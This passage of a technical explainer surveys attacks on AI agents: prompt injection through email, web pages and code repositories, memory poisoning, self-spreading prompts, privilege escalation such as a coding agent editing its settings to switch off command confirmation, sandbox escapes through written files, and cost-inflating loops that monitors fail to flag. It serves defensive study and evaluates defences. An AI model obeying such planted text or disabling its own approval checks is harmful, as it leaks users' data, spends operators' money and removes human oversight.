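| Payment | Money goes to a stranger's account | The bank's help, usually soon after the transfer |
| Code execution | An attacker's program runs on her computer | A rebuilt machine and new passwords, with no certainty about what the program did |

The mail assistant's four tools can produce only the wrong summary and the message. It would need more tools for the rest.

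The table's order is approximate, and timing can matter more than the type of action. A deleted folder is a small nuisance if the firm made a backup last night. The harm from a wrong summary is permanent once the director has sent out a bid priced from it. Stolen data belongs near the bottom of the table because the firm can't undo the disclosure.

Models don't seem to be most careful about the outcomes that are hardest to reverse. Gong and Deng attacked an undefended agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, after instructing it to obey commands in tool results so that the model's own caution wouldn't mask the effect of their defence. The agent carried out 56.9% of the attacks meant to do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 88.7% of those meant to steal data. They think the model treated the data attacks as low-risk because most of the tools involved only search for something.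 But a leak is harder to reverse than many bank transfers, so an operator shouldn't rely on the model to be most careful about the most lasting damage.

### Coding agents

A coding agent routinely runs commands to install packages, run tests and edit settings. An attacker who wants to run a program on the developer's machine may therefore need only the tools that the task already requires. Attacks that use only those tools are the hardest to block, and running an attacker's program is the hardest outcome to reverse. The machine often holds keys to other systems, and the code the agent writes may end up in software that thousands of people use.

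In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) rank code execution as the most severe outcome of prompt injection, partly because it can start a conventional break-in that no longer depends on the model. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Coding assistants were the target in seven of the 21 cases from 2025 onwards and none of the 15 earlier ones. In one of the seven, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that planted text could lead GitHub Copilot to add a back door to a program, and that the change could pass human review.

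More cases followed in July 2026. According to Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), text hidden on a web page could lead Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to rewrite its own settings and start an attacker's tool server with the developer's privileges. Amazon has fixed this. Two flaws in Cursor, another coding agent, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, also let an attacker run code without the developer clicking anything.

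A sandbox limits what an agent's code can touch, but it doesn't always contain the damage. Adversa AI describes a review of seven sandbox escapes in coding agents. The agents usually wrote files that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran, rather than breaking out directly. An operator who ranked the agent's actions by how easily they could be undone would have rated writing a file among the least harmful.

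### Writing to memory

Saving a note to memory is also a tool call, and it can carry an injection into later sessions. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In the retrieval-dependent form, the planted text stays in a store that the agent searches, and the agent reads it again whenever a search returns it. The mail assistant has this problem even though it starts each session with no memory, because the fake homeowner's email is still in the inbox. If the manager asks next month for every enquiry about lofts, the assistant will read the planted paragraph again.

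In the retrieval-independent form, the text is in a memory that the operator's software adds to the context whatever the user asks. Suppose the operator gives the mail assistant such a memory so that the manager needn't repeat herself. An email arrives saying that the foreman has a new address, and the assistant saves it. Two weeks later the manager asks the assistant to send him the alarm code for the site, and the code goes to the attacker. The context that day included what looked like a fact about the foreman, but no malicious instruction.

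*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) studies attacks that enter an agent's memory through tool results and take effect later. It criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker could reach the memory or the agent directly. That would usually require the victim's login, while sending an email requires only the victim's address.

After memory poisoning, the assistant treats the planted instructions or "facts" as the user's own preferences (Microsoft, 2026), which gives a stranger's text the user's authority.

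In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) tested how well a single email could plant a false memory in an agent. Their attacker gets no feedback and doesn't know which model the agent uses, what is already in its memory or when it will read the email. An attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, its replies don't reveal this, and the memory changes what it does in a later session. Across 56 test cases, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6.

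These rates are high for such a demanding definition of success, but they depend on the assumption that the user sees the agent's messages and not its tool calls or memory. A user who opened the memory file might well spot the false entry. Zhang and colleagues doubt that many people do, and their argument is strongest for agents that check mail on a schedule while the user is away, since there may be no visible reply.

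*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks through memory. An operator who wants an assistant that remembers more must accept some of this risk or check what goes into memory.

Researchers at Cisco put a harmless instruction into the memory file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, telling it to start each reply with a certain phrase, and it did so every time. When they planted bad security advice instead, the agent left out the warnings it should have given about storing a key. According to a summary on daily.dev, the attack used code that runs when a developer installs a package, and Anthropic has since mitigated the problem. Because the attacker was already running code on the machine,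 the case is better evidence of how strongly memory influences an agent than of how easily an email can alter that memory.

### Messages that carry the injection onward

An agent that sends messages can pass an injection to another agent. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with their own application. In March 2024, other researchers demonstrated Morris II, a self-replicating prompt for email assistants. An assistant that followed the prompt copied it into outgoing mail, where other people's assistants could read it. In October 2024, a demonstration called Prompt Infection showed a similar spread among agents working together in one system.

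If each affected agent writes to $n$ others, and each of those passes the text on with probability $p$, then one affected agent leads on average to

$$R = np$$

new ones. Below 1, the attack dies out. Suppose the assistant writes to all 200 people in the manager's address book. If one in 500 has an agent that passes the text on, $R$ is 0.4 and the attack soon stops. If one in 100 does, $R$ is 2, and the number of new victims doubles with each round until the attack starts reaching the same people again. A failure rate that one firm could live with may be too high when many firms use similar assistants. The attack also needs assistants that send mail without approval, so a manager who reads her outgoing messages can break the chain even if her assistant has been fooled.

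### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software. They describe a seven-stage kill chain, which is a list of the stages in an attack that helps defenders look for places to interrupt it. Their stages include persistence and spread.

1. *Initial access*: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. *Privilege escalation*: the text gets the model past its restrictions. They mean jailbreaking, which isn't what the term usually means in computer security.
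3. *Reconnaissance*: the model, following the text, finds out which data and tools are within reach.
4. *Persistence*: the text survives into later sessions.
5. *Command and control*: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. *Actions on objective*: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data or making a payment.

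An attack can skip or combine stages, although command and control requires persistence. The email to the bookkeeper needs only the first and last stages if the model does not refuse to send it.

According to the paper's abstract, at least 21 of the 36 cases passed through four or more stages. The introduction gives the figure as at least 15, but the case-by-case table supports the higher one. Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five.

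That trend should be treated with some caution. An email that waits in an inbox counts as persistence, so EchoLeak gets four stages even though it could take the data in a single reply. The table shows no lateral movement in 2023, although Greshake and colleagues had already built an application that emailed its planted text to a user's contacts. The cases mix researchers' demonstrations with other incidents, so longer chains may partly reflect what researchers chose to try next. The list of stages is useful even without the trend, because it draws attention to defences that work after an injection has succeeded.

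### Browser agents in July 2026

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks for a user who is often logged in to her mail and bank. Since 1995, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers that have agents in January and February. In four of them, text planted on one page could lead the agent to read data from another site. Priyadarshini reported the results on July 3 in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (2026).

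These attacks need only the tools the agent already has. An agent opens a bank statement the same way it opens a recipe, with only the address changed. The operator can't remove the ability to open pages without making the agent useless.

Later that month, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four disclosures in about ten days and concluded that they shared one flaw. One concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The security firm Manifold found that another extension in the same browser, if it could run code on Claude's website, could fake a click to start any of nine fixed tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of the tasks read the user's mail, latest document or calendar. By default, the user had to approve the task, but if she had turned on "Act without asking", it ran without a prompt. Manifold raised the flaw's severity score from 7.7 to 9.6 for that setting.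 It had reported the flaw in May, and there was no patch as of July 14.

The attacker in this case can choose one of nine prompts that Anthropic wrote, but can't change its wording. Anthropic had restricted outside callers to these prompts in response to an earlier flaw. The action is unauthorised only because the user never asked for it. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that malicious extensions could also manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, so the danger isn't limited to one company's product.

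Adversa AI reports a flaw in ChatGPT through which one click on a phishing link could create a new agent under the attacker's control. The agent inherited the victim's connections to other services, with approvals turned off, and checked the attacker's inbox for messages every five minutes. This gave the attacker persistence and probably command and control. Willison (2026) notes another attack, also disclosed in July, that used Claude's web-reading tool to leak the memories Claude had stored.

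In each of the July attacks, software used the victim's accounts or data for someone else. The attacks differed more in how they started. Adversa AI attributes them to content that the agents read, "not code the attacker ran", but in the Claude for Chrome case the attacker needed a script in the browser. A filter on incoming text would have stopped only some of the attacks.

### Where the cases fall in OWASP's list

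OWASP (2025) released a list of ten risks for agentic applications on December 10, 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. Three of the risks, summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), cover most of the cases above. In *agent goal hijack*, malicious content changes the agent's objectives or decisions. In *tool misuse and exploitation*, the agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an unclear prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input. In *memory and context poisoning*, corrupted memory or retrieved material affects what the agent does later.

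| Case | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A summary request ends in an email to the bookkeeper | Goal hijack, then tool misuse | The planted text gives the agent a new objective |
| An outside address appears on the copy line | Tool misuse | The agent is still doing the manager's job |
| The assistant saves a false address for the foreman | Memory poisoning, then tool misuse | The damage comes in a later session |
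| A web page leads a browser agent to another site | Goal hijack, then tool misuse | The agent uses its ordinary ability to open pages |
| An extension fakes a click in Claude for Chrome | Identity and privilege abuse, a separate entry | The attacker borrows the user's logins without writing any text |

Several cases need two entries because OWASP's categories mix causes with effects. TechRepublic describes the categories as a possible chain, in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse and then to failures in other systems. Attacks that spread are harder to classify. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes memory and context poisoning as working "across sessions or agents", which would cover a self-replicating email, but OWASP's list also has entries for insecure messages between agents and for cascading failures. An operator who counts incidents by entry could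 therefore easily count the same one three times.

Tool misuse also includes mistakes that involve no attacker, such as sending a file to the wrong person named Dave after an unclear request. Manifold used OWASP's older list for language-model applications and classed the fake click as indirect prompt injection. That classification seems questionable, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and the flaw was in who could trigger it.

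## Privilege escalation: acting with someone else's rights

The browser extension that faked a click in Claude for Chrome could start a task that read the user's mail, even though the extension could not read the mail itself. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining the ability to do something that one's own rights do not permit.

The term comes from shared computers. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual examples from Linux and Unix, where someone with an ordinary account exploits a bug in a program or in the core of the operating system. In vertical escalation, they gain higher rights, such as an administrator's. In horizontal escalation, they get into another ordinary user's files. At the building firm, a bricklayer who changed his own rate of pay would have escalated vertically, and one who opened the foreman's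 payslip would have escalated horizontally.

In a variation on phones, two apps combine their permissions. Android gives each app its own permissions, and Ji and colleagues describe one app that can read the user's mail credentials and another that can reach the internet, so together they can send the credentials out. The mail assistant already holds both permissions, so it can do this without a second app.

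### Four forms in agents

| What happens | Attacker's starting rights | Rights gained | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider acts with the user's rights | Can send her an email or edit a page her agent reads | Whatever her login allows the agent to do | Between outside text and the user's login |
| A low-rights user acts with the agent's own account | Can talk to the agent | Whatever the operator's account allows | Between the user's account and the agent's |
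| An agent widens its own permissions | Can put text in front of a restricted agent | Actions that used to need approval | Between the agent and the settings that limit it |
| A weak agent passes a request to a stronger one | Controls an agent with few tools, or can plant text for it | The stronger agent's tools | Between the two agents |

The fake homeowner is an outsider acting with the user's rights. He could email the manager, and he ended up with a bid he had no right to open.

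The lamp shop's agent has a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. A customer who talks the agent into a refund is acting with the shop's rights. Ji and colleagues built a smart-home example of this problem, in which a guest and the owner share one agent. The guest may leave messages but may not open the front door. In one test, the owner asked the agent to give a daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added text with a different ID to that message, and the agent gave access to the wrong person. The agent was running CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before any model reads outside text, but the attack changed only the ID and not the sequence.

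Microsoft (2026) found a case between these two forms. Claude Code GitHub Action runs Anthropic's coding agent in automated GitHub pipelines, which often hold secret keys to other systems. The agent could expose those secrets when it processed bug reports or comments from untrusted users. The software removed secrets from the environment of commands the agent ran, but this protection did not cover the agent's file-reading tool. The attacker is a third party who writes text, like the fake homeowner, but the rights belong to the pipeline rather than to a person.

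GitHub Copilot's agent mode had a flaw (CVE-2025-53773) that let the agent widen its own permissions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how text in a source file or bug report led the agent to edit a settings file, which switched off the step where the developer confirms each command. The agent then ran a command chosen by the attacker. This was possible because the agent had permission to edit files in the project, and the confirmation setting was stored in one of them.

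Kashyap and colleagues put their defence, Argus, in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a hijacked agent has little chance of switching it off. In tests with four recent models, Argus stopped 61% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model. It still has to match what a program does on the machine with what the user asked for, which is much harder than checking a file permission.

Ji and colleagues showed how a weak agent can use a stronger agent's rights in a home system that already had an agent for the door locks. The user installed a search agent from an outside supplier. The search agent had no tool for locks, but its hidden system prompt contained an instruction to ask the other agents to unlock the front door, and the lock agent did so. An honest search agent that read planted text could cause the same result. Ji and colleagues made this work on several multi-agent systems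 but gave no success rates, so their demonstrations show only that the attack is possible.

### When every call was permitted

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 22, 2026) describes a flaw involving Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and reviewing changes to it. An attacker could hide text there that would lead a developer's coding agent to access sensitive data. Throughout, the agent used the permissions of the developer, who was reviewing code and was entitled to access everything the agent opened.

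Arguably, nobody's privileges escalated in the Azure case. The reviewer could open the data, the agent ran with the reviewer's rights, and the server correctly granted each request. An engineer can find and fix a bug that lets someone become administrator of a Unix machine, but a security team would find no broken permission check in the Azure case.

But the attacker could not reach the data before the injection and could direct an agent to it afterwards. Hardy's compiler also broke no operating system rule when it overwrote the billing records. On Android, an app with no right to the phone's location can get it through the settings app, and Ji and colleagues count this equivalent case as privilege escalation.

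This second argument seems stronger, because a firm sets access rules to control what people can get, and it hardly matters which program fetches it. The first argument does identify the right fix. No permission check failed, so the operator has to give the agent fewer rights, either at all times or while it is reading other people's text. But the first argument doesn't apply to the Copilot flaw, where the agent gained a power it didn't start with.

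### Three names for the fault

Calling the Azure agent a confused deputy means accepting that a permitted call can still abuse privilege if the program makes it on the wrong person's behalf. David C suggests estimating the harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the mail assistant, the attacker would have the manager's inbox, her files, a web browser and her email account. This method is less helpful for deciding how much power the agent should have been given.

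OWASP deals with that under "excessive agency", an entry in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. The entry covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the output. OWASP traces the problem to too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy. In one of its examples, which is close to the mail assistant, an application only has to summarise incoming mail, but the tool its developer chose can also send mail.

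This entry applies whether or not anyone escalated privileges, so it would also cover a file sent to the wrong Dave with no attacker involved. In the Azure case, it leads us to examine why an agent reviewing one change could open anything else. But an agent may need every right it has, as the mail assistant does for the timber delivery, and an attacker can still abuse those rights by planting a paragraph.

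The "Identity and privilege abuse" entry in OWASP's December 2025 list for agents covers how agents inherit, store and pass on credentials. An agent often has no identity of its own. If it uses the reviewer's login, the server can't distinguish its requests from the reviewer's. If it had a separate login, the server could grant it fewer rights, and the log would show which requests came from it. Separate logins help most with service accounts and with chains of agents that hand work to each other. But they don't establish who wrote the text that led to a request, so a mail assistant with its own login and the right to send mail could still send a bid to a stranger.

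An operator can use the idea of excessive agency to decide which rights to remove before the agent starts work, while the confused deputy problem concerns the rights the agent keeps.

### Dropping to the writer's privileges

David C cites an "attractively simple" rule for those remaining rights, from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A firm wouldn't let a random outsider use its privileged tools, so it shouldn't let a model use them while the model processes that outsider's email.

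The rule only makes sense if rights can fall and never rise. An email from the director shouldn't give the manager's assistant the director's rights. If $R_u$ is the set of the user's rights, and $R_1$ to $R_n$ are the rights of the people whose text is in the context, the agent keeps only the rights they all share:

$$R = R_u \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

In the timber delivery example, the assistant starts with the manager's rights, so it can search her inbox. Once the supplier's email is in the context, the assistant is limited to what the supplier may do. The supplier may look at the council's website, so the assistant can fetch the page about the road closure. But the supplier may not search the manager's files or send mail in her name, so the assistant can't look up the foreman's address or email him. Two of the four tool calls fail. The manager learns that the timber is coming on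 Thursday and has to tell the foreman herself.

| Request | Whose text the assistant reads | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Do the jobs on a list that only the manager can edit | Hers | Everything, until a job involves somebody else's text |
| Summarise the morning's mail | Eleven senders' | The summary, but no replies |
| Tell the foreman about the timber | The supplier's and the council's | Finding the answer, but not sending it |
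| Answer routine enquiries from customers | Strangers' | Drafts for her to send |

Taking away the assistant's rights does not fully protect even the summary task, because the other ten emails are already in the context beside the planted paragraph. The fake homeowner has no right to read them, but anyone may visit a web page, so the assistant would keep that right and could send their contents to the attacker's server as part of a web address. To prevent this, the operator would have to process each email in a fresh context with no other private data, or block every channel through which the assistant could send data out. Eleven separate runs would cost more than one, and none of them could connect a council email about a closed road with a supplier's email about a delivery.

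In return, the operator doesn't have to detect injected instructions. When the assistant reads the delivery schedule, which the site supervisor can edit, it is limited to his rights. He can't open the folder of bids, so nothing he writes in the schedule can make the assistant open it. The rule also stops him from getting the bids by emailing to ask for them.

The rule removes very little useful function when the possible attacker is the user. If the payroll agent drops to the bricklayer's rights whenever he types to it, he keeps all the access he was supposed to have, including to his own payslip. The rule mainly limits agents that read strangers' text on behalf of someone with wide rights, such as the mail assistant.

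The software also has to identify who wrote the text. A web page with comments or a folder of old attachments has many authors, some of them unknown, so the assistant would have to drop to the rights that anybody has. An attacker who steals an account can get around the rule, but only up to the rights of the account's owner. The attacker would gain little from this assistant with the supplier's account, but might gain a great deal with the director's.

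### Splitting the agent in two

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built something close to this rule. In their definition, the attacker can only supply data that the agent reads through its tools. The attacker escalates privileges by gaining unauthorised access to the user's private data or by causing an action that requires the user's permission. The data need not contain an instruction aimed at the agent. For example, a false installation guide counts if the user has told the agent to find a guide and follow it.

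Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) uses two agents instead of one agent that loses its rights. Each has its own access token, a digital key that determines what the agent may open. The trusted agent has the user's full rights but never sees untrusted text, only a label that stands for it. When it needs information from the text, it sends a question to the untrusted agent, which reads the text with a restricted token. The trusted agent receives the answer as another label.

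For the timber delivery, the trusted agent would ask for the delivery day and put the resulting label in a message to the foreman. Before the message went out, software would alert the manager that outside data was about to enter a privileged action, and show her the data, its source and where it was going. If she approved, the software would replace the label with "Thursday" as the message went out, and the job that fails under the strict rule could finish. If the agent had to take instructions from the email, she would have to approve that as well.

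Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models from 2024. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on 39% to 81% of tasks without PFI, depending on the model, and on none with it. PFI also raised the share of tasks that the agent finished without an attack succeeding, from 28% to 56% on AgentDojo and from 3% to 68% on a set of file-handling tasks.

The zero is partly a result of the scoring, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the agent warned the user, although a real user might have clicked "approve". They also report no false alarms, but they count an alarm as false only if the data was trusted or the action needed no privilege. A manager who has to approve a genuine delivery date would probably call that a false alarm. On AgentDojo, a user would see about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 if they had to approve every tool call.

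PFI also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens on AgentDojo, and it more than tripled both time and token use on the file-handling tasks. Kim and colleagues examined 108 cases in which the ordinary agent finished a task and PFI did not. In 76% of them, the trusted agent had mishandled the untrusted data, most often by using a label incorrectly. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes, but PFI would still raise alerts.

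### Any action beyond the request

Ji and colleagues define escalation by what the user asked for, so it doesn't matter what the agent had permission to do. Let $T_q$ be the smallest set of tool calls and messages between agents that will carry out the request $q$. An agent escalates if it produces any call or message $\tau$ such that

$$\tau \notin T_q$$

A tool call includes its arguments, so a payment to the wrong account is an escalation even if the user wanted a payment. The Azure agent also escalated as soon as it opened something the review didn't require.

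This settles the dispute about permitted calls, but it makes the definition very broad. An agent that fetches a weather forecast it didn't need has escalated, although nobody has gained anything. Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents exceed a request only when an attacker prompts them to. Even so, almost any injection that causes a tool call counts as privilege escalation, whether or not anyone gained rights. Kim and colleagues' definition keeps that distinction. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that software often can't determine $T_q$ in advance, which is the problem Gong and Deng had when they tried to predict each request's tool calls.

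Their defence, SEAgent, therefore uses mandatory access control instead of trying to work out $T_q$. Under mandatory access control, software enforces fixed rules whatever the model outputs. The operator labels each tool, agent and database, for example by how sensitive its actions are and whether its content is verified. SEAgent records how information moves during a job and blocks forbidden paths. One rule forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. In the smart-home case, information went from the unverified search agent to the lock agent and then to the door, so SEAgent kept the door shut.

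On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. Attacks that planted text in a database the agent searched succeeded 50% to 80% of the time without a defence, and also never against SEAgent. On API-Bank, a test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools, but raised them on 5% of tasks that needed three or more (two cases). Both cases began with a Wikipedia search. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop the alarms but would also mean trusting a site that anyone can edit.

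SEAgent probably reduces usefulness more than these results show. Ji and colleagues measured security on AgentDojo but measured completion of harmless tasks on API-Bank, where fewer tasks may depend on text from strangers. In their larger multi-agent tests, they left the rules out because the tools were simulated, so those tests measured speed and task completion but not false alarms.

Another SEAgent rule forbids any path from unverified outside content to a tool that changes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The timber delivery needs such a path, from the supplier's email to a message in the manager's name. If the operator labelled the inbox and the mail tool accordingly, SEAgent would block the message to the foreman, just as the privilege-dropping rule does. The operator could instead have SEAgent ask the manager, who could permit the path once or always. If she chose "always",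 the next planted email could use it without her approval.

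## Denial of service: stopping an agent or running up its costs

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, useless or too costly to run. An attacker who only wants the assistant to fail can keep the message about Thursday's timber from reaching the foreman, and so can SEAgent.

An agent is available if it answers, finishes the task, and does so at a cost its operator can bear. Each of these can fail without the others. The mail assistant might stop replying. It might reply but refuse to search the inbox, which it is perfectly able to do. Or it might tell the foreman about the timber as asked, but use $3 of computing on a four-cent job. (An attacker who gets it to delete the firm's bids makes the bids unavailable, but the assistant still works.)

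The manager would notice at once if the assistant stopped, but she might mistake a refusal for a limit of the product. She would probably never learn about the overspending, because she pays a flat monthly fee and the software company pays for the model by the token. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Indirect injection usually harms the user, but in this case it harms the operator, which pays for the extra tokens.

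### NIST's three classes

Vassilev and colleagues list three ways planted text can make a model less available and take their examples from the 2023 demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues.

| Class | What the planted text does | Effect on the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consuming tasks | Gives the model long, useless work to do before it answers | The summary comes late or never, and the operator pays for the extra work |
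| Disabled capabilities | Leads the model to believe it may not use a certain tool | It says it can't search the inbox, although the search tool works |
| Disrupted output | Changes the form of what the model writes | The reply is empty, or the next tool call fails |

A disabled capability may be the hardest of these for an operator to spot, because no software has failed. In the log, the assistant made fewer calls than usual and apologised. Defences can also disable a capability without any attacker. The PIGuard filter, for example, kept GPT-4o from finishing tasks that depended on instructions in outside text.

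If the operator has set no spending limit, a time-consuming task keeps running up the operator's bill. A limit caps that loss, but an agent that reaches it stops with the user's task unfinished.

### How this differs from flooding

In a traditional flooding attack, the attacker sends a server so much traffic that it can't respond to other users. The attacker has to rent or hijack enough machines to generate that traffic, and the defender can look for the surge and block its sources.

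An attacker who plants text may send only one email, and the victim's own agent does the work. MITRE, the nonprofit behind the CWE catalogue, calls an attacker's influence "asymmetric" when a product lets the attacker use excessive resources without doing equivalent work. Attackers have long sent servers short requests that take a lot of computing to answer, and Kumar and colleagues cite such attacks as their inspiration.

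An agent makes the attack harder to block because the expensive requests come from a legitimate user's account. Limiting requests per account works reasonably well against a lamp shop customer trying to run up the shop's costs. But when a planted email runs up the mail assistant's costs, the requests come from the manager's account, so the limit locks out the victim.

### Why OWASP moved it up

OWASP (2026) moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth in the new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications, published on August 3. The entry covers applications that allow excessive, uncontrolled use of a model, which can interrupt the service or run up unsustainable costs. Such use can also let someone steal the model by querying it to make a copy, so the entry is broader than denial of service.

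Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP moved the entry because of the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now emphasises cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. Reasoning models, images and chains of tools raise the cost of a single request. An article of the same title by the security firm Mend.io (2026) attributes the move to the practitioners whose votes largely determine the ranking, and says that these costs now show up on invoices.

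These explanations are compatible, and they show why OWASP now asks for more than a limit on the number of requests. One request may cost a thousand times as much as another, so Invicti reports that the new entry calls for spending caps, controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it crosses a set limit.

### Loops, reasoning and tool calls

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents repeat an action in a loop until they ran out of permitted steps. They ran 144 test cases, with a second model simulating the tools. The attack raised the task failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% for an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 9.1% to 32.1% for one running on GPT-4.

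In those tests the attack text was part of the user's request. The researchers also built a working Gmail agent, where the loop attack succeeded 90% of the time when placed in the user's request but only 20% of the time when placed in an email. With an agent that analysed spreadsheets, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in the request and never in a file. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The differences are still a reason not to apply a success rate for direct injection to an agent that only reads strangers' mail.

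Later researchers left the task intact and raised its cost. Kumar and colleagues targeted reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for these steps and often hide them. Planted text gave the models extra problems to work through, which increased reasoning tokens 13-fold on one set of factual questions and 46-fold on another. The answers stayed correct, so a user would have no reason to complain about them. For coding agents, the paper reports the largest increase as 17-fold in one place and 12.7-fold in another. At the $270 per million output tokens that the paper quotes for GPT-5.5 Pro, 10,000 unnecessary reasoning tokens cost $2.70.

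*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack by the tool supplier. A malicious MCP server drew the agent into a series of long, unnecessary calls before returning the correct result. The experiment covered six models and 464 simple tasks in a simulator. In 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks, the agent ran up the cost and still completed the task correctly.

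The paper's headline figure is a 658-fold increase in output from Mistral Large, which normally wrote 87 tokens per task and wrote 57,255 under attack. Seed-32B wrote even more under attack, 85,037 tokens, but its increase was only 66-fold because it normally wrote 1,298. Since the multiplier depends as much on a model's normal output length as on the attack, total tokens are more useful to an operator estimating losses.

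Zhou and colleagues also found that other people's work on the same hardware ran at about half its usual speed. An attack could therefore slow down an operator that runs its own model as well as raise its costs, while an operator that rents a model would mostly just face higher costs.

### What a cap saves

The mail assistant's context grows with every tool result, and the provider charges for the whole context each time the model runs. A long result that arrives early is therefore paid for again at every later step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, study attacks that exploit this, which they call denial of wallet. If the context starts at $P$ tokens and each result adds $T$, then $N$ runs of the model process a total of

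$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

input tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of runs.

Suppose the assistant starts with 2,000 tokens, each result adds 1,000, and the provider charges $2 per million input tokens. (This leaves out the model's output and the discount many providers give on recently processed text.) The timber job takes five runs, so it uses 20,000 tokens and costs 4 cents. If planted text keeps the assistant going for 50 runs, the job uses 1,325,000 tokens and costs $2.65, about 66 times as much for ten times as many runs.

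A cap of ten runs would limit the cost of this attack to 13 cents. But it wouldn't limit the size of each result, and if results were 20,000 tokens long, ten runs would cost $1.84. A cap on spending limits the cost in both cases. If the operator sets it at 20 cents, five times the normal price, the software stops the original attack after 13 runs, at just under 21 cents. The total slightly exceeds the cap because the software can count the cost of a run only after it has been incurred.

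In tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, the attacker controlled the output of a tool that the agent already had permission to use. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents. Of 69 attacked sessions, 51 cost more than 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The researchers then tested a 10-cent cap alongside their other limits, using seven sessions designed with knowledge of those limits to see how much spending could still get through. The most expensive of these cost 10.5 cents.

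A cap doesn't make an attack fail. Zhou and colleagues found that under tight limits, the agent still tended to use up most of what it was allowed. An operator should therefore assume that every attacked job will cost the full amount. If $n$ jobs meet the planted text, the cap is $B$, and a single run can cost at most $m$, the loss is no more than

$$n(B + m)$$

If the assistants of 10,000 customers read the same planted page one morning, the software company loses about $2,080 with the 20-cent cap and $26,500 without it. A daily limit on the company's total spending would reduce the loss further, but once the attack used up that limit, every customer's assistant would stop. Separate daily limits for each customer would limit the damage to the accounts the attack reached.

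The operator can also reduce the cost of keeping old results. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that keeping them in full raised the average cost of one set of tasks by 21% to 36%, compared with shortening or deleting them. But when old results were deleted, agents finished only 2 of 12 tasks that needed earlier information. When ordinary software replaced the results with short summaries of the facts, agents finished 10 of the 12 with one provider and 11 with the other.

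Operators probably can't leave these limits to their tool suppliers. The same researchers read the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. When they reported the problem, the maintainers of MCP's Python software replied that the application using it was responsible for limiting what goes back into the context.

### An attack, a loop or an expensive request

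An agent that has made forty calls may be under attack, or it may be stuck in a loop, which is among the most common agent failures even without an attack. It may also be doing legitimate work that needs that many calls, such as comparing every timber quote from the past three years at the manager's request.

Reading the log may not reveal an attack. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety models judge the full record. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The extra calls looked like steps the tool required, and nothing in them was offensive or dangerous.

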